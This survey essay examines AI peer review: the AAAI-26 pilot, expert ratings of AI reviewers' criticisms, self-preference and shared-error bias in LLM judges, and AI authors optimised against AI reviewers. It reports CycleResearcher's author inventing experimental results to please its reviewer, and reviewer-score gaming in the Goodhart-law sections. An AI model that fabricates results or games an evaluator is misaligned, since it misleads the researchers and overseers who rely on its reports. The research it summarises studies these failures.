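A rejected team's account is more encouraging. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to improve on the method in an existing paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to Agents4Science. The reviewers found the work technically sound and clearly presented, but criticised the small improvements, modest novelty, shallow theory and lack of comparisons with other methods. The team agreed with all of these criticisms. They explained, for instance, that the system keeps changing its code until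 it beats the original method and never checks why a change works, so some of its successes may be luck.

### Advice for authors and reviewers

The weaker claim that AI can help doesn't require an AI reviewer to have good overall judgement, because authors can ignore bad advice and human reviewers can check a suspected error before acting on it.

Several experiments have tested AI feedback that is not used directly in review decisions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes one that covered 31,020 manuscripts on arXiv. Authors who received AI feedback were about 13% more likely to revise their paper within a month than those in a control group. The effect was larger for authors with less access to established networks of colleagues who could comment on their work. The experiment measured how often authors revised, not whether their papers improved.

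*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that in 2025 ICLR tested an AI agent that gave reviewers comments on their reviews. The study covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments updated their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) randomly assigned some reviewers in 2026 to a permissive or a conservative policy on language models.

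### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial of complete AI reviews took place at AAAI's 2026 conference (AAAI-26), which reviewed papers from August to November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members could read it when choosing which papers advanced to a second phase, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

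Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, found that a single request to a model produced poor reviews, so they split the work into stages. The system first made a text version of each paper, because GPT-5 had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then examined five aspects of the paper in turn:

1. whether the evidence supports the paper's main story
2. whether the presentation is clear
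3. whether the experiments are adequate
4. whether the equations, proofs and algorithms are correct
5. how the work compares with published research

GPT-5 could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A second model, o4-mini, checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected those it flagged. In a separate test, the staged system found more planted errors than a single prompt did.

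The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, covered the cost by donating credits for its models, so the figure probably leaves out the time people spent building the system and checking its output. The team checked 1,356 citations from a sample of 100 reviews. All the cited works existed, though one citation gave the wrong venue. By contrast, an automated check at Agents4Science flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the AI-led papers.

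AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about each review, from -2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria and worse on three. The table gives the differences in average rating that Biswas and colleagues highlight.

| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
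|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

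These figures need care for two reasons. First, answering was voluntary, and 58% of respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful. Reviewers in general may be less keen, since *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews. Second, the overall averages compare different groups of people. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, which would make human reviews look worse if authors are harsher about any review of their own paper. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

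Committee members thought the two kinds of review complemented each other. Of those surveyed, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Others were nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings.

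The pilot gives good evidence that conferences can produce AI reviews cheaply and that many people like them, but little evidence that the reviews improve decisions. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group.

### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge reviewers' criticisms one at a time. A survey response about a whole review can't show whether each criticism in it is right. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in physics, biology, medicine and other fields. The journals had published the human reviews, and the original manuscripts were public, so the AI reviewers could read what the human reviewers had read.

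The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each ran as an agent that could open the supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web except the publisher's sites. It could raise at most five criticisms of a paper and had to support each with quotations. This was artifact-aware review, unlike the manuscript-only review in Lu and colleagues' test.

The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. For those with at least some significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer.

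| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human, the other two models were not statistically different from the best human, and all three beat the worst human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's as good as or better than the best human's in 49% of cases.

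The AI reviews were limited to five criticisms, which complicates this result. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter condition for the AI, but it also made the models choose their best points, while human reviewers could list every small problem they noticed. The human reviews contained about nine criticisms on average and the AI reviews about four. The best human reviewers received 544 ratings that passed all three tests, and GPT-5.2 received 259. An author would get a higher proportion of useful criticisms from GPT-5.2, but about twice as many from the best human reviewer.

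Significance is also partly a matter of opinion. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance 60% of the time and on its correctness 86% of the time. The raters evidently knew which reviews came from AI, because the survey asked them to compare each AI reviewer with the human ones.

### Recurring weaknesses and strengths

The scientists also wrote comments, from which Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses. Five of these accounted for 189 of the 260 comments about weaknesses.

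| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Not knowing what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Harsh demands, or demands outside the paper's scope | 46 |
| Claiming that something is missing when the paper includes it | 37 |
| Repeating what the other AI reviewers said | 28 |
| Vague or wordy criticism with no clear request | 24 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. The criticism was reasonable by general standards of open science, so it was a mistake only if reviewers should apply a field's customs rather than question them.

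In one of the clearer mistakes, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a correction for that bias, with an equation. Kim and colleagues think such errors happen because an agent that reads many files has to summarise earlier ones to make room for later ones, and loses details.

The most common strength was careful checking of statistics and methods, which the scientists mentioned 45 times. Another 28 comments praised the AI reviewers for reading the code. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a quantum physics paper with the team's code and found that a reader couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the team had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

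Kim and colleagues then built an automatic benchmark, PeerReview Bench, from 78 of the papers. An AI judge measures precision, the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that pass all three tests, and recall, the share of the human reviewers' good criticisms that the AI also makes. In results from May 2026, newer models did not do better overall. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 71% and a recall of 39%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.4 was more precise than GPT-5.2, at 94%, but its recall was only 27%.

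Allowing more criticisms made a bigger difference. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 instead of five, its recall rose to 42% and its precision stayed about the same. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public reviewing service, had a recall of 45% but a precision of only 60%.

### Overlap between reviewers

Journals and conferences use several reviewers partly because different people notice different problems. To see whether AI reviewers also notice different problems, Kim and colleagues compared every possible pair of criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper and counted how often both made the same point about the same part of it. GPT-5.4 made most of these comparisons, and agreed with people on 93% of a test sample. The criticisms matched in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3% of pairs from two humans and 5% of pairs from an AI and a human.

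The length of the reviews explains part of the gap between 21% and 3%. Two reviewers who each make four criticisms, three of them shared, match in 3 of 16 possible pairs, or 19%. If they each make nine and share three, they match in 3 of 81, or 4%. The AI reviewers still overlapped much more than the humans did, because reviewers in the first case share three quarters of their points and those in the second share only a third.

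A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human made 26%, so adding the AI gave about as much variety as adding another person. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

Replacing all the human reviewers would change the feedback much more. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the parts of the paper that 83% of the human criticisms addressed, but they made only 46% of those criticisms. They also repeated one another, so the second and third added less than the first. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend adding AI reviewers to a human panel rather than replacing it.

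## The case that an AI reviewer rewards an AI author's biases

An AI reviewer may overlook a flaw for the same reason that an AI author introduced it. Critics of AI reviewing argue that a language model tends to overrate its own text, and that models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so choosing another model as the reviewer only partly solves the problem. They also argue that when a reviewer's scores decide which ideas, drafts or training examples are kept, the author's output drifts towards what the reviewer scores highly, whether or not it is good science.

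Most experiments behind this argument used news summaries, chatbot answers or exam questions, which are easier to control than research papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched human-written ones, but the difference in scores isn't enough to establish its cause.

### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognise and favour their own summaries of news articles. Each model saw two unlabelled summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and chose the better one. In a separate test, it had to say which one it had written. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the order alone often changed the answer. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 89%.

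All three models favoured their own summaries. To check whether those summaries were better, the researchers collected 900 human comparisons. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by a much wider margin. It could also pick out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, giving them a short extra round of training, on summaries of 500 articles with each summary's author marked. Both models became more than 90% accurate at recognising their own summaries, and the more accurate a model became, the more it favoured them, in a roughly linear relationship. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or counting vowels, fell on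 the same line.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Training a model to pick its own summary when asked "which is yours?" might also teach it to pick that summary when asked "which is better?".

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, that models favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. If a model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

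perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gave each word in a text a probability of one quarter, the text would have a perplexity of 4 for that model. Lower numbers mean more predictable text, and text that a model wrote usually has a low perplexity for that model.

The team compared eight models' judgements with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of any model, and three of the weaker models slightly underrated their own answers. But people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so the 42.5% is based on only 278 comparisons, many of which may have been close.

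Most of the models the team could test favoured predictable answers more than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. An AI reviewer with this preference could favour papers by any model that writes in a similar way. The team couldn't test whether predictability explains the bias of GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

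### Whether the preference is deserved

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better, rather than because the model is biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that simple win rates can't distinguish these explanations, since a strong model should often choose its own answer.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions, whose answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The models that gave the best answers were also the best judges. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own. On the other two subjects, the strongest models were correct in 81% to 89% of such cases.

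But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Both results are possible because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. The reply therefore explains most self-preference among strong models, at least on questions with clear answers. It is less reassuring for peer review, where a reviewer's main job is to find mistakes the author missed.

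Even those wrong choices may be guesses rather than favouritism, since a judge that guesses when it can't solve a problem will pick its own answer about half the time. To separate guessing from bias, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, its original choice did not depend on who wrote the answer.

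The team applied this test to 37,448 comparisons, using the data and methods of four earlier studies. Difficulty in judging accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those methods had measured. The table shows some of the results. A negative number in the last column means the judge was less likely to choose its own bad answer than another model's.

| Judge | Task | Cases | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
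|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 59 | 49% | −18 points |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries | 114 | 47% | −22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 129 | 33% | −5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 324 | 44% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 58 | 65% | +23 points |

The first two rows repeat the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. Self-preference disappeared there but remained on several other tasks, especially among larger models. Roytburg and colleagues also found that asking a judge to reason step by step did not consistently reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that long reasoning clearly reduced harmful self-preference.

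This is the most important correction to the original idea, but it doesn't make AI reviewers safe to use on AI-written papers. The test subtracts any favour that a judge shows to both its own bad answers and other models' bad answers. A reviewer that can't tell a bad AI-written paper from a good one will accept bad papers whether or not it prefers its own.

### What remains after the correction

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favour answers from models in their own family. Models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, answered 194 general requests, and a judge from each family compared the answers in pairs. No model judged its own answers.

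The team compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other three judges' support for those same answers. All four families showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. The usual method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. By that measure, Qwen appeared biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

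Independent human ratings of the answers didn't explain the bias away. At 6.7 points, the bias was larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of a popular ranking, so it could matter in a close contest. The order of the answers had a larger effect. When the team swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice in 55% of cases.

Predictability seems to explain much of the family effect. A judge's average perplexity was about 2 for text from its own family and about 4 for text from the others. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect, because text from one family has much else in common.

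Other work suggests that predictability is not the only cause. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own output when comparing only highly predictable texts, and the bias was stronger for output that they identified as theirs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test in which models judged their own and other models' selections, which carried no trace of writing style. The models showed no significant self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. The bias returned when labels marked a selection as the judge's own or another's.

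Yet *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models failed to identify their own text, even though nearly all could name the family they belonged to. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

So a model can favour its own text without identifying it as its own. Removing authors' names from papers, as conferences already do, would probably remove little of an AI reviewer's bias.

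### Shared mistakes

A conference could avoid self-preference in the narrow sense by choosing an AI reviewer from a different developer than the AI author's. That would help less if the two models had learned the same mistakes.

Measuring shared mistakes is harder than it sounds, because good models agree often simply by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this with a measure they call CAPA, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It applies to multiple-choice questions and has three parts:

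observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(i) × p₂(i)

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i, and the sum runs over all the options. The models give the correct answer average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, respectively, and n is the number of options. The formula for chance agreement assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers.

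Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, always with complete confidence. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.41. If they give the same answer to 70% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

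Goel and colleagues gave 39 models thousands of difficult exam questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice versions to calculate CAPA similarity scores and each model's true accuracy. Nine AI judges then marked the same models' free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models also tended to be more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

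A judge without an answer key marks an answer against the one it would give, so it passes mistakes that it would have made. This "favour" can therefore arise without a preference for any style.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of exam results to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

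| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, after allowing for other differences, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for those with the same base architecture. On Helm, the effect of a shared company was smaller, at 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The team's equation for Helm predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

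Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors when they were right. These problems cast some doubt on the size of the effect and how fast it grows with accuracy, but they don't explain why models from the same company agree more than others do. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Neither study covers the models of 2026.

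Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the marks of models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company. It also lowered the marks of more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the marker was mistaken. By analogy, an AI reviewer could accept mistakes it shares with an AI author and penalise an author who was right about something most models get wrong.

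### What selection does to a bias

A bias in one review may cost a conference one bad decision. Its effect grows when someone generates many papers and keeps those that the reviewer scores highest. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that

score = quality + shared taste + noise

Quality is what the reviewer should reward. Shared taste is whatever else all reviewers from one model family reward, such as a familiar style. Noise is the random variation from one review to the next. The three are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An AI author writes ten papers and keeps the one with the highest average score.

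| Reviewers | Expected quality of the winner | Expected appeal to the reviewers' taste |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Five from one family | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Five with independent tastes | 1.30 | 0.26 |

The best of ten draws from such a distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect reviewer would pick a paper of quality 1.54 on average. With imperfect reviewers, the expected quality is 1.54 divided by the square root of the score's total variance. That variance is 3 for one reviewer, 2.2 for five from one family (1 + 1 + 1/5) and 1.4 for five with independent tastes (1 + 1/5 + 1/5).

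Adding reviewers from the same family averages out the noise but not the taste they share, so the expected quality could never exceed 1.09, no matter how many are added. Five independent reviewers do better because their tastes partly cancel out.

Selection still helps in every row, since a randomly chosen paper would have an expected quality of 0, but the score exaggerates the improvement. With one reviewer, the winner's score averages 2.67 above the mean, and only a third of that margin reflects quality. The distortion would be worse if an author could please the reviewer more easily than it could improve the science. *Review Arcade* (2026) applies Goodhart's law here, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

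An AI model can also select work before there is a paper to review, as GPT-4o did when it chose which of The AI Scientist's experiments to extend.

### Systems that learn from an AI reviewer

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CycleResearcher*, went further than selecting papers and trained an AI author to please an AI reviewer. They first fine-tuned a reviewer, CycleReviewer, on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers and their human reviews. They fine-tuned the author, CycleResearcher, on more than 12,000 published papers. The two models then went through repeated rounds of training:

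1. The author wrote three papers from the same list of references.
2. The reviewer simulated several reviews of each paper and averaged their scores.
3. The training program used the highest-scoring paper as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example.
4. It adjusted the author to make text like the good example more likely and text like the bad one less likely.

The AI author invented its experimental results to save time, as Weng and colleagues openly state. They were studying planning and writing, and left real experiments to other systems. The reviewer was therefore rewarding papers for plausible results, since none were real.

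The training had a modest effect. The smallest of the three versions of the AI author averaged 5.36 on the reviewer's ten-point scale with it and 5.12 without it. Selection had a much larger effect: when the team generated 100 papers and kept the best, the average rose to 7.02, above the 5.69 that the same reviewer gave to papers that conferences had accepted.

Three human experts disagreed with the AI reviewer. They read papers that the team had selected in this way and gave them an average of 4.8, which is 1.6 points below the 6.4 that accepted ICLR 2024 papers had received from their human reviewers. The AI reviewer had scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted ones. The comparison is rough because different people scored the two sets of papers and the experts read only a small number. The experts also didn't score any unselected papers, so selection may still have brought a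 real but smaller improvement. *CycleResearcher* does report that the experts preferred its papers to those of the 2024 AI Scientist, which averaged 3.6.

The largest version of the AI author was built on Mistral-Large-2, which was also the reviewer's base model. That version scored 5.15, lower than the 5.38 for a version built on Qwen2.5, from another developer. This counts against a simple self-preference explanation, because sharing a base model with the reviewer was not enough to produce a higher score.

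A more recent system, *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), uses AI reviews to guide an agent as it revises research papers. The agent received 30 ICLR papers with their code, of which 25 had been rejected and 5 were borderline acceptances. It ran new experiments, changed the code and rewrote the text, but had to keep each paper's central idea. In the main test, it worked from the original human reviews in the first round and from a new AI review in each of the next four. The AI reviewer saw only the latest manuscript, not its own earlier comments or scores.

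The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. To test whether the agent had only learned what this reviewer scores highly, the team also had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer score every version, without showing the agent the results. Its average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, so the gain was a little over half as large with a reviewer that had not guided the revisions.

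Vats and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine improvement. Some of the improvement was surely real, because the agent carried out experiments that human reviewers had asked for. By the team's count, it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. A system that could persuade its reviewer without improving the paper would probably have resolved more of the weaknesses in the idea.

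But the size of the gain is uncertain. Choosing the best of five revisions raises the average score even if the scores vary only at random. The outside reviewer was also an AI, so it may have shared some of the first one's biases. In a comparison group, the agent revised papers from a fixed prompt without any reviews, and its scores rose much less. The Stanford reviewer didn't score that group, so the advantage of revising from reviews was shown only in scores from the reviewer that wrote them.

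### Authors and reviewers adapting to each other

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how the same process could affect a whole research community. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they design to get through review, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment, which checks the important claims, and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

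Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that use proxies. The model then has two central equations:

advantage of acceptance-oriented research for an author = α + βy

advantage of proxy assessment for a reviewer = γ + κx

If β is positive, proxy reviews make acceptance-oriented research more rewarding. If κ is positive, acceptance-oriented research makes proxy reviews more attractive, for example because it increases the number of papers to review. Each strategy spreads while it pays better than its alternative. The main example uses these values for authors, with an accepted paper worth 1 to its author:

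| Research | Cost to the author | Accepted under careful review | Accepted under proxy review | Scientific value if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.1 | 45% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 45% | 1.0 |

If every review is careful, an exploratory author can expect 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, and an acceptance-oriented one 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. If every review uses proxies, the exploratory author can expect 0.25 and the acceptance-oriented one 0.55. The two kinds of research do equally well when a quarter of reviews use proxies, so authors can start to switch to acceptance-oriented research while most reviews are still careful. Reviewers prefer proxies once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented.

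The community settles into one of two stable states, depending on where it starts and how quickly each side adapts. In the first, all research is exploratory and all reviewing is careful, while in the second, all research is acceptance-oriented and all reviewing uses proxies. Reviewers accept 65% of submissions in both states, so publication counts look the same. But the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first and 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 in the second, which is 40% lower.

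Leaving the worse state is difficult because neither side gains by changing alone. An exploratory author would still meet proxy reviewers, and a careful reviewer would still receive many acceptance-oriented papers. In this example, an institution could guarantee a move to the better state by having independent assessors carefully review more than 75% of papers. A large enough reward for careful reviewing would also work, and it could end once enough authors and reviewers had switched for the new habits to continue without it.

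Liu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and don't claim that any conference is in the worse state. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 each instead of 0.6, that state would produce more scientific value than the other. If a rise in acceptance-oriented research didn't push reviewers towards proxies, both starting points the team tested would lead back to careful review. The 40% loss therefore depends on these assumptions, and it is still unclear how strong the two effects are in practice.

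In the model, making papers quicker to write is also a concern even where reviewing is good. Suppose that acceptance-oriented authors can write two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one. Under fully careful review they now expect 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors, so acceptance-oriented research spreads before any reviewer becomes less careful.

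## What a generated paper costs

Published estimates of the cost of one AI-generated paper range from about $9 to about $1,120, but they count different expenses. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated less than $15 per paper and argued that this low cost could open research to many more people. But the estimates give the cost of writing a paper, whether or not reviewers would accept it.

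### Four estimates

The team ran the 2024 version of The AI Scientist with four language models in three areas of machine learning. In each run, a model proposed about 50 ideas. The team divided the cost of the run by the number of papers it finished, so the estimated cost per paper includes the ideas that failed. The table adds up the three runs for each model. The scores are averages from the system's own AI reviewer, on a ten-point scale.

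| Model | Ideas | Finished papers | Cost of three runs | Cost per paper | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 83 | $750 | $9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 45 | $900 | $20 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 72 | $360 | $5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 90 | $30 | $0.33 | 3.2 |

Papers generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o together cost about $13 each on average, within the team's stated range of $10 to $15. GPT-4o was expensive partly because its typesetting code often failed, so the total cost was spread over fewer finished papers. DeepSeek Coder cost almost nothing, but its papers often lacked sections or results.

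These costs are mostly fees for the language models. Lu and colleagues call the cost of running the experiments negligible, but each run took about 12 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. If each processor rents for $2.50 an hour, that adds $240 to a run, about as much as Claude's fees. A paper would then cost about $18 with Claude and about $8 with DeepSeek. The team notes that the experiments were small and would probably have taken about as long on cheaper processors, so the added cost could be much lower.

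The later version of the system costs about ten times as much. Jeff Clune, one of its creators, estimated around $140 for a paper that took up to 15 hours, according to Scientific American. The increase is probably mostly because this version writes its experiments from scratch and could try up to 57 variants of them in the workshop trial.

Tang and colleagues report that the public run of FARS cost about $186,000, or $1,120 for each of its 166 papers. The run used 21.6 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. This is the most complete of the four estimates because it includes both the computing cluster and the model fees for the whole run.

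*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest cost, about $9 per paper. ResearchArena, the project it describes, tested how well ordinary coding agents do research with only brief written guidelines. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total.

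That figure seems to cover only access to the agents. The project's web page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, lists $200 for a Claude Code subscription, $200 for Codex and $100 for Kimi Code, which comes to $500, or about $4 a paper. Two months of all three at those prices would cost $1,000, which may explain the difference.

| System | Cost per paper | What the figure counts | What it leaves out |
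|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | $10–15 | Model fees, including failed ideas | Hardware, people's time |
| The AI Scientist, later version | About $140 | Clune's estimate for one paper | Probably the drafts and experiments that the team discarded |
| FARS | $1,120 | Hardware and model fees for the whole run | Development, people's time |
| ResearchArena | $9 | Apparently subscriptions only | Hardware, people's time |

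### Why the estimates differ by a factor of 100

A FARS paper cost about 120 times as much as a ResearchArena paper, probably mostly because of hardware. FARS had 160 graphics processors for 417 hours, or about 400 processor-hours per paper. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that accounts for about $800 of the $1,120 cost per paper. A ResearchArena paper took about 8 hours on average, on a computer with at most one graphics processor. The 2024 AI Scientist used about 4 processor-hours per paper.

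ResearchArena's cost leaves out hardware, which makes it look cheaper, but not by enough to explain the gap with FARS. Its computers ran for about 930 hours in total. Even at $1 an hour, each paper would cost about $17, and a FARS paper would still cost more than 60 times as much.

The teams also paid for their models in different ways. The FARS total includes the cost of about 130 million tokens per paper, while the ResearchArena team apparently paid flat monthly fees. A subscription can cost much less than paying per token for the same use, but it usually has a usage limit. A group that wanted thousands of papers might therefore pay well over $9 for each.

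In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues use an earlier FARS total of $104,000, or about $1,040 a paper. Their web page lists $186,000 beside the 102 FARS papers they had scored, although that money paid for all 166.

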